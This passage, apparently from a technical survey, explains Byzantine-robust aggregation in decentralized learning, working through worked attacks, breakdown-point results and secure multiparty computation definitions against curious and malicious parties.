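1. The agent puts all the received models and its own into a trusted set.
2. It computes the weighted average of the trusted set.
3. It removes the model furthest from that average, but never its own.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has removed q models, then takes the weighted average of the rest.

A's first average is 20.84. IOS removes the model furthest from it, which is 100, and the remaining models average 1.05, the mean of the honest models. B also gets 1.05, so IOS leaves no gap between A and B against this attack.

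IOS needs symmetric mixing weights, and the usual way to compute them requires agents to know how many neighbours their neighbours have. A Byzantine agent can lie about this number. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents first map the graph with a separate protocol that tolerates such lies.

### Standard attacks

Sending 100 is a weak attack because the number is easy to spot. Researchers test their defences against stronger attacks, three of which are common.

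In a sign-flipping attack, a Byzantine agent averages the models of the victim's non-Byzantine neighbours and sends the victim the negative of that average. E would send A −1.067. The message has a believable size but points in the opposite direction, which tends to undo the progress of training.

In an isolating attack, the Byzantine agents choose their messages so that the victim's ordinary weighted average equals the model it already had. E would send 0.8 to A, 1.3 to B, 0.3 to C and 1.8 to D. None of these numbers is absurd, but each of the four agents ends the round with the same model it started with, as if it had no neighbours.

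The ALIE attack (short for "a little is enough") hides false models within the natural spread of honest ones. For each parameter, the attackers send the average of the victim's non-Byzantine neighbours plus a small multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose E sends A the number 1.25, about one and a half standard deviations above the average of B, C and D. With IOS, A's first average is now 1.09, and the model furthest from it is C's 0.9. So A discards an honest model, keeps the false one and ends up at 1.1375. If E sends 0.85 to B in the same way, B discards D's model and ends up at 0.9625. A and B now differ by 0.175, whereas the enormous false values had no effect.

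In practice, the subtle attack is not always the most harmful. Ye and colleagues ran a test with ten non-Byzantine and two Byzantine agents, in which each non-Byzantine agent held images of only one handwritten digit. Sign-flipping and a similar attack did the most damage. Both made the trimmed mean and self-centred clipping unstable even without privacy noise, and noise makes the problem worse. IOS performed well against both attacks.

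### Measuring robustness

An attack can show that a rule is weak, but only a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A common definition for a single aggregation, which Touat and colleagues use, is (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F with n inputs, of which at most f are Byzantine and f is less than n/2, satisfies it if for all inputs and every subset S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ (κ/|S|) · [sum of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over all i in S]

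Here x̄_S is the mean of the inputs in S. The right-hand side is κ times their variance, so the output's maximum distance from the honest mean is proportional to the spread of the honest inputs. If those inputs are all equal, the output must equal their mean. The inequality has to hold for every possible S because nobody knows which inputs are honest.

The honest models in the example have a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 0.0125. The trimmed mean of 1.1 has a squared error of 0.0025, which is 0.2 times the variance. The ordinary average of 20.84 has a squared error more than 31,000 times the variance, and this error has no upper limit because E can always send a larger number.

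This definition suits a server, which computes one output from all the inputs. In a decentralized network, each agent sees different inputs and computes its own output, so Wu and colleagues compare the whole set of outputs with an ideal averaging step among the non-Byzantine agents alone. They describe this step with a virtual mixing matrix W. Its entry wₙₘ is the weight that agent n would give to agent m's model, Byzantine agents have no place in it, and each row sums to one. Agent n's ideal output is then x̂ₙ, the sum of wₙₘ·xₘ over itself and its non-Byzantine neighbours. The contraction constant ρ limits how far the actual output can be from it:

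‖output of agent n − x̂ₙ‖ ≤ ρ · max ‖xₘ − x̂ₙ‖

The maximum covers agent n and its non-Byzantine neighbours. The matrix is "virtual" because it appears only in the proofs and no agent uses it. With equal weights for A to D, x̂ is 1.05 for every agent, and the honest model furthest from it is 0.15 away. The simple trimmed mean differs from x̂ by 0.05, so its ρ is at least 0.05/0.15 = 1/3.

Even with ρ = 0, the agents may reach the wrong result if W gives some of them more influence than others. Its skewness measures this:

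χ² = (1/|R|) · ‖Wᵀ1 − 1‖²

Here 1 is a list of ones, and Wᵀ1 contains the total weight that each agent receives. χ² is zero if every agent receives a total of one. Suppose three agents are connected in a line, and each averages its own model and its neighbours' with equal weights. The end agents receive 5/6 each and the middle agent receives 4/3, so χ² is about 0.056. In the long run, the middle agent's data count for 3/7 of the result and the others' for 2/7 each, so the agents minimise a different average from the intended one.

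The trimmed mean has this problem on most sparse graphs. IOS and self-centred clipping avoid it, because their virtual matrix adds a Byzantine neighbour's weight to the agent's own and leaves all other weights as they were. The following bounds come from Ye and colleagues' formulas, for a complete graph of ten non-Byzantine and two Byzantine agents and a model with at least ten parameters:

| Rule | Bound on ρ if the agent removes every Byzantine message | Bound on ρ otherwise | χ² on sparse graphs |
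|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 1.3 | 4.1 | Usually above zero |
| Self-centred clipping | Does not apply | 1.5 | Zero |
| IOS | 0.2 | 5 | Zero |

IOS has by far the best bound when it catches all the false messages, but loses that advantage when it misses some, as in the ALIE example.

Ye and colleagues prove that the non-Byzantine agents will come to agree if ρ is below λ/(8√|R|), where λ is at most 1 and measures how well W mixes. With ten non-Byzantine agents, ρ would have to be below 0.04, and every bound in the table is well above that. The condition is evidently much stricter than necessary, because IOS did well in the sparse network of their experiment even though its bound there was 1/3. The values of ρ and χ² are more useful for ranking rules, and the rule with the lowest values did perform best in that experiment.

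### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the share or weight of Byzantine agents beyond which no guarantee of robustness holds. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, derived an upper limit on it for arbitrary graphs. The limit depends on b, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any non-Byzantine agent has, and on μ, the algebraic connectivity of the graph of non-Byzantine agents. μ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with each agent's number of non-Byzantine neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. It is zero if the graph is disconnected, and small if cutting a few edges would split the graph into two large parts.

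Gaucher and colleagues call an algorithm robust if it always brings the non-Byzantine agents closer, in mean square, to the average of their starting values. They proved that no algorithm can be robust on all graphs with given values of b and μ if 2b ≥ μ. In a complete graph, μ equals the number of non-Byzantine agents, so the Byzantine agents must make up less than a third of the total. Lamport and colleagues found the same limit for unsigned messages.

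The proof also resembles the story of the three generals. It uses three groups of agents of equal size, and each agent has exactly b neighbours in each of the other two groups. The first two groups are honest and the third is Byzantine. Suppose the first group holds 0 and the second holds 1, and the Byzantine agents send −1 to the first group and 2 to the second. An agent in the first group receives −1 from one group and 1 from the other. Both values are equally far from its own, and it cannot tell which group is honest, so moving toward either value may take it away from the true average. An agent in the second group has the same problem with 0 and 2.

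Sparse graphs do badly by this measure. In a torus of a hundred agents, one of them Byzantine, the rest of the graph has a μ below 1, while 2b is 2. No guarantee that depends only on b and μ can cover this network. But the theorem proves only that some graph with these values defeats every algorithm, so a particular graph may tolerate more, as Gaucher and colleagues point out.

They also proposed a rule, CG+, which is self-centred clipping with a threshold that each agent can compute:

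1. The agent measures the distance from its own model to each neighbour's model.
2. It uses the (b + 1)-th largest of these distances as its threshold.
3. It shortens every longer difference to that threshold.
4. It adds the sum of the differences, multiplied by a step size, to its own model.

At most b distances come from Byzantine neighbours, so the threshold cannot exceed the largest honest distance. A's distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 99. With b = 1, the threshold is the second largest distance, 0.2. With a step size of 1/5, A again moves to 1.08.

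To test the rule, Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack called Spectral Heterogeneity. The attackers find two large parts of the graph connected by few edges and send messages that push them in opposite directions. In the test network, 26 honest agents formed two tightly connected groups of 13, and each honest agent had six Byzantine neighbours. Agents that dropped the most distant models failed to learn to classify handwritten digits, while agents that used CG+ succeeded. Ordinary self-centred clipping did about as well as CG+, but it used a rule-of-thumb threshold with no theoretical justification.

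The 2024 paper described the breakdown point of CG+ as optimal, because its guarantee required only 2(b + 1) < μ. In the revised version, published in 2025 as *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx replace CG+ with CS+, a rule whose threshold is the 2b-th largest distance. Its guarantee requires the stricter condition 4b < μ, which allows about a fifth of the agents in a complete graph to be Byzantine. They call it an open question whether any practical rule can reach the limit.

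CS+ is still a large improvement on earlier guarantees. According to Gaucher and colleagues, Wu and colleagues' analysis requires 8b·√|R| to be at most μ, which allows only one Byzantine agent in a complete graph with a hundred non-Byzantine agents. CS+ can handle 24 in the same graph, and no algorithm can handle more than 49. In the revised paper's experiments, Spectral Heterogeneity was more effective than ALIE against IOS, but CS+ withstood Spectral Heterogeneity. The success of IOS in Ye and colleagues' tests may therefore not carry over to networks with a weak point.

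Staying below the breakdown point does not guarantee a good result. Each round of averaging brings the honest agents' models closer together, but it also lets the Byzantine agents shift the average a little, and these shifts add up. After many rounds, the honest agents may agree almost perfectly on a value that is further from the true average than their own models were at the start.

Sparse networks also make robust training slow. *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* (Li, Cao and Song, 2026) bounds the number of rounds before a method starts to benefit fully from having many agents. For existing robust methods, the bound grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − λ), where 1 − λ is the network's spectral gap, a measure of how fast it mixes (this λ is not the one in Ye and colleagues' condition). Halving the gap multiplies this bound by 64.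 The paper's own method, BRED, reduces the sixth power to a square if the Byzantine share is small, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by four. BRED adapts a known technique that corrects for differences between agents' data. This technique can accumulate errors when combined directly with robust aggregation, and BRED prevents that by making the corrections smaller.

### The error that differing data leave behind

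Honest agents' models differ because the agents estimate their gradients from random samples and because they hold different data. Both kinds of variation make Byzantine agents harder to detect, but only the first is easy to reduce. An agent can average its gradients over several rounds, which is called momentum, or use one of many variance reduction methods. Hu and colleagues, for instance, developed a method for problems with few data points and many parameters that has each agent compute only a few entries of its gradient in each step.

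No such technique removes the second kind, because an honest agent with unusual data can look exactly like a liar. Suppose that at most one of five agents is Byzantine. The data of A, B, C and D fit the value 0 best, those of E fit 5 best, and the loss is half the squared difference. There are two possibilities that B, C and D cannot tell apart:

- E is Byzantine and has made up its data. The correct answer is the best value for A to D, which is 0.
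- A is Byzantine and only pretends to have the same data as B, C and D. The correct answer is the best value for B to E, which is 5/4 = 1.25.

B, C and D receive the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same answer. That answer will be wrong by at least 0.625 in one of the two cases, however many rounds they train. If E's data fitted 50 instead of 5, the error would be at least 6.25.

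The same error appears in the convergence proofs. Gaucher and colleagues measure the differences in data with ζ², the mean squared distance between the agents' own gradients and the average gradient. If the agents average several times after each gradient step, the squared gradient that remains after long training is, up to a constant factor,

δ · ζ² / (γ · (1 − δ))

For CS+, δ is 4b/μ, and the guarantee fails when δ reaches 1. γ lies between 0 and 1 and is small for large sparse graphs. The error disappears if there are no Byzantine agents or if all agents have the same data. Otherwise it remains and grows quickly as δ approaches 1. Wu and colleagues' bound on the lasting error has a similar form, with ρ²|R| + χ² multiplying the variation in the data.

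Ye and colleagues conclude that exact convergence to the optimum is impossible when Byzantine agents are present. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proves that its method achieves it. The agents first train with an existing robust rule. Each agent then computes two gradients on data it has held back and sends them to its neighbours, which use them to score the sender. Agents cut their links from neighbours with suspicious scores and continue with ordinary training on the remaining graph.

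The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues assume that all honest agents draw their data from the same distribution. An agent with unusual gradients is then probably Byzantine, and the ambiguity between A and E cannot arise. They also model a Byzantine agent as one whose data come from a different distribution, and the agents check for such neighbours only once. An agent that can send anything could send honest gradients during that check and false ones afterwards.

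## Does protection against Byzantine agents also protect against curious ones?

A Byzantine agent may send anything, so it can follow the protocol exactly and study what it receives, just as an honest-but-curious agent does. A defence that kept data private from every Byzantine agent should therefore also keep it private from every curious agent.

Robust aggregation does not protect against curious agents. The (f, κ)-robustness inequality limits how far a rule's output can be from the mean of the honest inputs, but it does not limit what anyone learns about those inputs, so a rule could satisfy it even if the agents published all their raw data.

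For example, suppose the five agents in the complete graph replace averaging with the version of the trimmed mean in which each agent keeps its own model. E is curious but follows the protocol. A ends the round at 1.05, as it did with ordinary averaging, and E can calculate this because it has all five numbers. When A next takes a gradient step of size 0.1 on its private record and sends 1.00, E works backwards as before to find that the record is 0.55. The trimmed mean doesn't stop this attack because it only changes how A combines the models it receives, and E uses the model A sends.

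Privacy defences have the opposite gap. Local noise can hide A's record, but it doesn't stop E from sending 100.

Cryptographers have a definition of security that covers both secrecy and correctness, so it is a fairer test of the belief that protection against Byzantine agents also protects against curious ones. Even under this definition, a protocol can be secure against malicious parties but not against curious ones.

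### Comparing a real run with an ideal one

If the parties all trusted an incorruptible outsider, they could send it their inputs, and it would compute the function and return the results. The parties would learn nothing else, and none of them could falsify the calculation. Usually no such outsider exists, so the parties run a protocol among themselves. As Lindell (2017) explains in *How To Simulate It*, the protocol is secure if an adversary can do no more harm in it than in the ideal run with the trusted outsider.

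For a semi-honest party, the comparison works like this:

1. Take the party's view in a real run.
2. Give an algorithm, the simulator, only the party's input and its result.
3. Let the simulator make up a view from these.
4. Ask whether any efficient algorithm can tell made-up views from real ones with more than a negligible advantage.

If none can, the party learned nothing new from the messages, because it could have run the simulator itself. Ordinary averaging fails this test. E's real view contains the other four agents' models, but a simulator given only E's own model and the average can compute only the sum of those four models.

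A malicious party may replace its real input with another, so Lindell's definition lets the adversary do the same in the ideal run. The definition then compares the real and ideal runs by looking at the adversary's output and the honest parties' results together. If the adversary learns too much in the real run, its output will differ from anything possible in the ideal run, and if it falsifies the calculation, the honest parties' results will differ. A protocol that meets the definition therefore provides privacy, correctness and independence of inputs. Independence of inputs means, for example, that a corrupt bidder in a sealed-bid auction cannot arrange to bid exactly one dollar more than a rival.

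Lindell's version also lets the adversary stop the run after seeing its own result. If most parties are honest, protocols can achieve full security, meaning the honest parties always get their results.

"Correct" has a narrower meaning here than in robust learning. A result is correct if it is the function's value on the inputs that the parties actually enter. If the function is the ordinary average and E enters 100, the correct result is 20.84, and E has not violated the protocol. To limit E's influence, the parties would have to compute a robust rule inside the protocol, as some learning systems built on secure computation do.

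### A protocol that fails only against semi-honest parties

Hazay and Lindell (2010) point out in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* that a protocol can be secure against malicious adversaries but insecure against semi-honest ones. They attribute this to a technicality in the definitions.

A well-known example uses the OR of two bits, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A holds a bit a, B holds a bit b, and only B should learn a OR b. In the protocol, A sends its bit to B, and B works out the answer. *MPC with Friends and Foes* (Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, 2020) cites *The All-or-Nothing Nature of Two-Party Secure Computation* (Beimel, Malkin and Micali, 1999) for this example.

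If B is malicious, the simulator must reproduce B's view, which contains a. It enters 0 instead of b, and the trusted party returns a OR 0, which is a. The protocol is secure against a malicious B because B learns only what it could have learned in the ideal run by lying about its input. A malicious A can only send the wrong bit, which amounts to entering a different input.

If B is semi-honest with b = 1, the answer is 1 whatever a is, so B should learn nothing about a. The simulator must enter B's true bit and gets 1 back, so it cannot determine which bit A sent. B sees that bit in the real run, so the protocol is not secure against a semi-honest B.

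The two conclusions differ because only the malicious simulator may change its input. Hazay and Lindell resolve this by letting a semi-honest adversary change its input too, so that security against malicious adversaries implies security against semi-honest ones. This changes the definition but not the protocol, so B still sees *a*. Showing that a protocol protects against a curious B that enters its true bit requires a separate proof under the original, stricter definition.

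Replacing an input to an ordinary average cannot cause the anomaly, because an agent that knows the average for one input of its own can calculate it for any other. With a robust rule, a false input can reveal more. If the five agents compute only the median of their models, E enters 1.05 and gets 1.05 back, which means that two of the other models are no higher and two are no lower. If E enters 100, it gets 1.1, the exact value of one of the other models. The malicious definition allows E to learn this value, but a curious E that enters its true model is not entitled to it.

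### What honest parties may learn

Classical definitions have another gap, which matters more for decentralized learning. They restrict what the adversary learns, but not what honest parties learn about each other, on the assumption that an honest party can ignore anything it was not meant to see. In decentralized learning, however, the agents that follow the protocol may themselves be curious.

Alon and colleagues illustrate the problem with Shamir secret sharing, which many protocols use to split a private number among the parties. Suppose A's secret is 7. A chooses a random slope, say 3, and gets the line 7 + 3z, whose value at z = 0 is the secret. Each agent receives the value of the line at a different point:

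| Agent | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Share | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 |

Two points determine a line, so any two agents can recover the secret together. A single share reveals nothing, because a line through that point can have any value at z = 0. (Actual protocols use arithmetic in a finite field, so that a single share is equally likely whatever the secret is.) To protect the secret from t colluding agents, A uses a polynomial of degree t instead of a line, so that recovering the secret takes t + 1 shares.

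Suppose that E is malicious and sends its share to B. B now knows that the line has the value 13 at z = 2 and 22 at z = 5. The slope is (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, so the secret is 13 − 2 · 3 = 7. E still has only one share and doesn't know the secret. A simulator can reproduce E's view, so the leak to B doesn't violate the classical definition.

This affects well-known protocols such as the one by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, which is secure if fewer than a third of the parties are malicious. Every party in that protocol begins by sharing its input in this way, so if t malicious parties send all their shares to an honest party, that party can reconstruct everybody's input.

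An attacker may have reason to expose data to an honest party even though the attacker gains no data. Laud and Pankova (2016), in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties*, describe such exposure as a liability for the party that receives the data. A hospital that receives another hospital's patient records this way has to remove them, which may involve scrubbing or destroying storage media, and the records might leak before it does. They concentrate on leaks through the protocol's own messages. In one of their examples, a malicious party generates a weak encryption key, another party encrypts a secret with it, and the honest recipient of the ciphertext can then read the secret.

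Alon and colleagues doubt that having B delete E's message is a general solution. Some systems cannot erase data reliably. E can also hide the share in a message that the protocol requires, if the protocol lets E choose some of the content. E could also divide the information among several honest parties, none of whom would notice anything until someone pooled their records.

Some protocols instruct honest parties to expose their data. Alon and colleagues cite a two-round protocol that tolerates one malicious party. If the honest parties identify that party, they reveal their inputs to other honest parties to finish the computation. For some functions, no two-round protocol can keep one malicious party from leaking private data to an honest one. Three rounds are enough to prevent this for every function if there are at least nine parties.

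### Friends and foes

Alon and colleagues' own definition also protects parties from their "friends". A protocol has (t, h∗)-FaF security, short for "friends and foes", if it passes two tests for every malicious adversary that controls at most t parties and every set H of at most h∗ other parties:

1. A simulator can reproduce the adversary's view, as in the classical definition.
2. Another simulator can reproduce the joint view of H, including any messages that the adversary sends outside the protocol. It receives the inputs and results of the parties in H, and everything that the adversary's simulator knew in the ideal run.

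The simulator for H receives this extra information because an adversary can always share what it is entitled to know. The Shamir example fails the test for H = {B} because the simulator would have to make up a share from E that leads B to the number 7, and it cannot determine that number. A stronger version of the definition requires the two views to be convincing together as well as separately.

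Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Alon and colleagues prove that protocols with full FaF security exist for every function of m parties if and only if

2t + h∗ < m

With five parties, a general protocol can tolerate one malicious party and up to two honest-but-curious ones (t = 1, h∗ = 2). With two malicious parties (t = 2), classical full security is still possible, but no general protocol can also stop them from leaking data to even one honest party.

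The possibility proof shows where the condition comes from. The parties first compute secret shares of the result, so that any m − t parties can reconstruct it and fewer cannot. The honest parties can then finish even if the t malicious ones refuse to help. But the malicious parties and those in H together hold t + h∗ shares, which must be less than m − t. With five parties and t = 1, reconstruction takes four shares, while E and two curious parties have three.

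If the curious parties had enough shares, E could abort after letting them see the result. The honest parties would start again with a default value in place of E's input, and the curious parties would see a second result. Two results from overlapping inputs can reveal more than either does alone, like the overlapping sums that Dekker and colleagues warn about.

The impossibility proof is easiest to follow with three parties, A, B and C, where A is malicious and B is curious. A and C each hold a random secret, and B holds a scrambled version of each, which it can check but not reverse. If these match the secrets, all three parties should receive both secrets. As the protocol runs, A and B together become able to work out the result, as do C and B together. At some point, one pair must be noticeably more likely to succeed than the other. Suppose it is A and B. A follows the protocol until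 then, stops, and gives B everything it has seen, without needing to learn anything itself. B is now noticeably more likely to obtain C's secret than C is to obtain the result. This cannot happen in the ideal run, where the trusted party gives B and C the same answer.

A simpler approach would be to count the curious parties as malicious and use a classical protocol that is secure against t + h∗ malicious parties. Alon and colleagues show that this does not work in general. In their counterexample, A, B and C hold the bits a, b and c, and only C should learn (a XOR b) OR c, where a XOR b is 1 if the two bits differ:

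1. A splits a into two random-looking bits whose XOR is a. It keeps one and sends the other to B.
2. B does the same with b, so A and B now each hold one part of both bits.
3. Each of them sends C the XOR of the two parts it holds.
4. C combines the two messages to get a XOR b, then works out the answer.

The protocol is secure against any two malicious parties. If C is one of them, its simulator can enter 0 for c and get a XOR b from the trusted party, as in the OR example. But an honest C with c = 1 should learn nothing about a or b. In the real run, C sees a XOR b, and if a malicious A reveals a, C can work out b. So security against two malicious parties does not guarantee FaF security with t = h∗ = 1.

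The counterexample is a particular protocol, and Alon and colleagues leave open whether a different protocol could always prevent such leaks. They show that security against an adaptive adversary that can corrupt t + h∗ parties is sufficient to prevent them. An adaptive adversary chooses which parties to corrupt during or after the run, so this definition of security has to account for an honest party whose records the adversary obtains later.

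Treating curious parties as malicious can also be too strict. For example, when three parties generate a random bit for two of them, no protocol can have full security against two malicious parties, but one can have FaF security with t = h∗ = 1. The general condition fails here, since 2t + h∗ = 3, but that condition is for computing every function, and this function has no private inputs to leak.

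### One adversary that does both

In the FaF definition, the malicious parties can send information to the curious ones but cannot receive any from them. A mixed adversary is a single attacker that controls some parties and reads the views of others, so it can use what it reads to direct the parties it controls.

Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer (1998), in *Trading Correctness for Privacy in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, asked how many parties such an adversary may corrupt if it has unlimited computing power. Let it control up to tₐ of n parties and read up to tₚ others. If the parties have a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone, and accept a negligible probability of failure, secure protocols exist for every function exactly when

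2tₐ + 2tₚ < n

Without broadcast, 3tₐ < n must also hold. The basic change to existing protocols is to share secrets with polynomials of degree tₐ + tₚ, so that all the corrupted parties together learn nothing about the secrets by pooling their shares.

The 1998 paper also gave a condition for protocols that never fail, but *An Error in the Mixed Adversary Protocol by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer* (Damgård, 1999) showed that the protocol needed a stricter one. The correct condition follows from *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1999). If the adversary can control up to tₐ of the n parties and read up to tₚ others, the condition is 3tₐ + 2tₚ < n. For example, five parties with one controlled and one read meet the original condition but not this one.

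The 1999 paper lets a designer list which sets of parties the adversary may control or read, rather than only limiting how many. This is useful if some parties are more trustworthy than others. For example, with three parties, earlier protocols tolerated at most an adversary that reads one of them. The paper's protocols can tolerate an adversary that either reads the first party or controls one of the other two, with a negligible probability of failure.

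With five parties, one of them malicious, these conditions allow the adversary to read one other party, while the FaF condition allows two curious parties. The FaF condition assumes limited computing power, so this example does not show that separate adversaries are always easier to resist. Alon and colleagues show that against unlimited computing power, the conditions for general protocols are the same under both definitions, provided that making a malicious party semi-honest never takes the adversary outside the permitted sets.

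When the adversary has limited computing power, FaF security and full security against a mixed adversary do not imply each other. A protocol that generates a random bit for two of three parties can have FaF security with t = h∗ = 1, but no such protocol can have full security against a mixed adversary that controls one party and observes another.

The converse failure is more surprising, since pooling information should only help an attacker. Alon and colleagues demonstrated it with a five-party protocol. Parties 1 and 2 each enter a password, and party 3 enters a secret. If the passwords match, parties 1 and 2 each receive one of the two shares needed to recover the secret. Otherwise they receive random strings. Party 2 also sends party 1 its password in encrypted form. A malicious party 1 cannot read the password but can submit the ciphertext as its own input. If it does, a deliberate flaw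 in the protocol gives party 2 both shares.

A mixed adversary that controls party 1 and reads party 2 gains nothing from the flaw. It knows party 2's password, so it could also have entered a matching one in the ideal run and collected both shares. But if the two parties do not collude, party 1 doesn't know the password, and party 2 should not be able to recover the secret. The mixed definition misses the leak because it assumes that party 1 already knows what party 2 knows. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on how the curious and Byzantine roles are assigned, which varies between learning papers.

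A less demanding goal is a single protocol that withstands either kind of adversary, but not both at once. *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, 2006) gives such a protocol for any function that takes each party's input once and returns the results once. The protocol is fully secure against any malicious minority, or against any number of honest-but-curious parties. With five parties, it can therefore withstand two malicious or four curious ones.

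The parties first compute shares of the result with a protocol that stays private however many of them are corrupt, but that a single party can abort. If nobody aborts, they combine the shares. If someone aborts, they start again with a protocol that relies on an honest majority.

Ishai and colleagues also proved that no such combination is possible in general for computations that keep a secret state between rounds. Suppose five parties share a secret so that no four of them can recover it. Then one party can destroy the secret by withholding its share, because if the other four could recover it without that party, they could also do so when all four are curious.

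### Parties that cheat only if they can get away with it

Full protection against malicious parties takes a lot of resources, and some cheaters may be easy to deter. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) considers parties that are willing to break the protocol but don't want the others to catch them, such as companies with a reputation to lose. It defines successful cheating as achieving something impossible in the ideal run.

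The strength of their guarantee depends on the deterrence factor, a number between 0 and 1. If an adversary cheats successfully with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least p times this factor. The guarantee has to be relative to p because an adversary that behaves honestly in 99% of runs can't be caught cheating in those runs.

Aumann and Lindell give three versions of the definition. In the strongest, the adversary may ask the trusted party to let it cheat. With a probability equal to the deterrence factor, the trusted party refuses and tells all honest parties who asked. Otherwise, the adversary receives everyone's inputs and may choose the honest parties' results. In the next weaker version, the adversary receives the inputs even if it is caught. This is a large difference for private data, since punishing a party doesn't undo the disclosure of a patient's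 record.

Their two-party protocol relies on spot checks. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them, and uses the remaining copy. With ten copies, a single bad copy goes unchecked one time in ten. Using three copies and splitting each input bit into three parts as a precaution gives a deterrence factor of 0.5. Using ten copies and ten parts gives about 0.9. At a deterrence factor of 0.5, the protocol is only a constant factor slower than a standard protocol for semi-honest parties.

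Training has many rounds, which makes repeated cheating risky. If each round is a separate run with a deterrence factor of 0.5, a party that cheats in ten rounds has at most about a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection. But a party may need to cheat successfully in only one round to obtain a record.

Aumann and Lindell state that security against malicious parties implies security against covert ones, which in turn implies security against semi-honest ones. The second implication holds only under Hazay and Lindell's repaired definition, as the protocol for the OR of two bits shows. That protocol is secure against malicious parties, and therefore against covert ones, but it reveals A's bit to a semi-honest B. Detecting cheating doesn't prevent this, because B follows the protocol.

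Deterrence also has no effect on agents that misbehave because of a fault. Aumann and Lindell's basic definitions may treat stopping halfway as cheating. They argue that an honest party can save its state to disk and resume after a crash, and they offer a stricter definition under which stopping never counts as cheating. Neither approach covers a machine that keeps running but sends wrong numbers, and a robust aggregation rule has to tolerate such a machine.

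## Can one agent be both curious and Byzantine?

Unlike a faulty machine, a malicious agent can choose what it sends based on what it wants to learn. Whether a system's privacy guarantee covers such an agent depends on how the designers assign the curious and Byzantine roles. Four papers on decentralized learning that address both threats each assign the roles differently.

### Who counts as curious

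Ye and colleagues assume that every agent may be curious and that some are also Byzantine, so their algorithm has to hide each non-Byzantine agent's gradients from every other agent.

By contrast, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Nonconvex Robust Optimization over Unsafe Multiagent Systems*, explicitly count only reliable agents, not Byzantine ones, as curious. Their reason is that a curious agent sees only the messages addressed to it, whereas Byzantine agents know everything about the network. Their third adversary is an outside eavesdropper, who reads every message but cannot see what happens inside an agent.

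Assuming an omniscient adversary is a sensible worst case for robustness, but it makes little sense for privacy, since an adversary that knows everything has nothing left to learn. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* similarly points out that many studies of Byzantine attacks in federated learning give the attacker the other participants' data or gradients, and so presume a privacy breach. A real malicious agent usually lacks this information and may want it.

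In *ImprovDML* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Byzantine agents, curious agents and eavesdroppers all try to learn private data. The Byzantine agents are omniscient, which here can only mean that they see all messages, not the private data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that privacy guarantees based on each agent's limited view, such as network differential privacy, do not work in networks with Byzantine agents.

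Touat and colleagues model a single adversary, with no separate curious agents. The adversary controls fewer than a quarter of the agents, and the rest strictly follow the protocol.

| Paper | Who may try to learn private data | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Every agent, with full collusion | The guarantee must hold even if all messages are public, so each agent adds its full share of local noise |
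| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | Reliable agents and eavesdroppers | The threat model promises no privacy against Byzantine agents; the noise may still provide some |
| Liu and colleagues, *ImprovDML* | Curious agents, Byzantine agents and eavesdroppers | The guarantee cannot rely on an attacker seeing only part of the network |
| Touat and colleagues | The agents that the adversary controls | One limit covers privacy and correctness, and curious agents that pool their views with the adversary count towards it |

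Suppose that E, in the network of five agents, sends A false models and also tries to work out A's record from A's replies. The threat models of Ye and colleagues and of *ImprovDML* both cover E in both roles. The privacy definition in the 2024 paper by Hu, Chen and colleagues excludes E because E is Byzantine. Touat and colleagues' model covers E, but if a curious B pools its view with E's, the adversary has two of the five agents, more than the model allows.

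The omission in the 2024 paper matters less than it seems to, because its agents add noise to their gradients to protect them from eavesdroppers, who see every message that a Byzantine agent could receive. Local noise can also limit what an agent can learn by deviating from the protocol. In Ye and colleagues' algorithm, E might send A a false model to try to make A's next gradient reveal more. But A clips its gradients to the same maximum length and adds the same amount of noise whatever model it starts from, so the limit on what E can learn still holds. Without noise there is no such limit, and an attacker that deviates can learn much more than one that only reads the messages it receives.

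### Reading and interfering without a server

Pasquini and colleagues studied both kinds of attacker in decentralized SGD and compared each with a hostile participant and a hostile server in federated learning. Their communication networks included a torus of 36 agents, random graphs in which all agents have the same number of neighbours, and a social network with 32 members. The agents trained ResNet20, an image-recognition model, on colour photographs divided among them at random.

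The passive attacker knew its neighbours but not the rest of the graph. It used a simple form of membership inference, guessing that a record was in the training data if the model's confidence on that record was high enough. A federated participant can apply this test only to the global model, but a decentralized agent can apply it to each neighbour's model.

The two systems learn at different speeds, so Pasquini and colleagues compared models with the same generalization error, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The neighbours' models leaked more than the global model, even when the average gap across the network was close to zero. Until the agents agree, each model reflects its owner's data more than anyone else's. The difference in leakage disappeared once they had agreed.

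Giving agents more neighbours reduces this leak because their models mix faster. In random graphs of 36 agents, membership inference became less accurate as the number of neighbours per agent rose from 3 to 24. But an attacker with more neighbours also receives more models, which it can compare to isolate each agent's contribution. An attacker connected to all of a victim's neighbours can calculate the victim's gradient exactly, as a server can in federated learning. Pasquini and colleagues used such gradients to reconstruct photographs from batches of 16.

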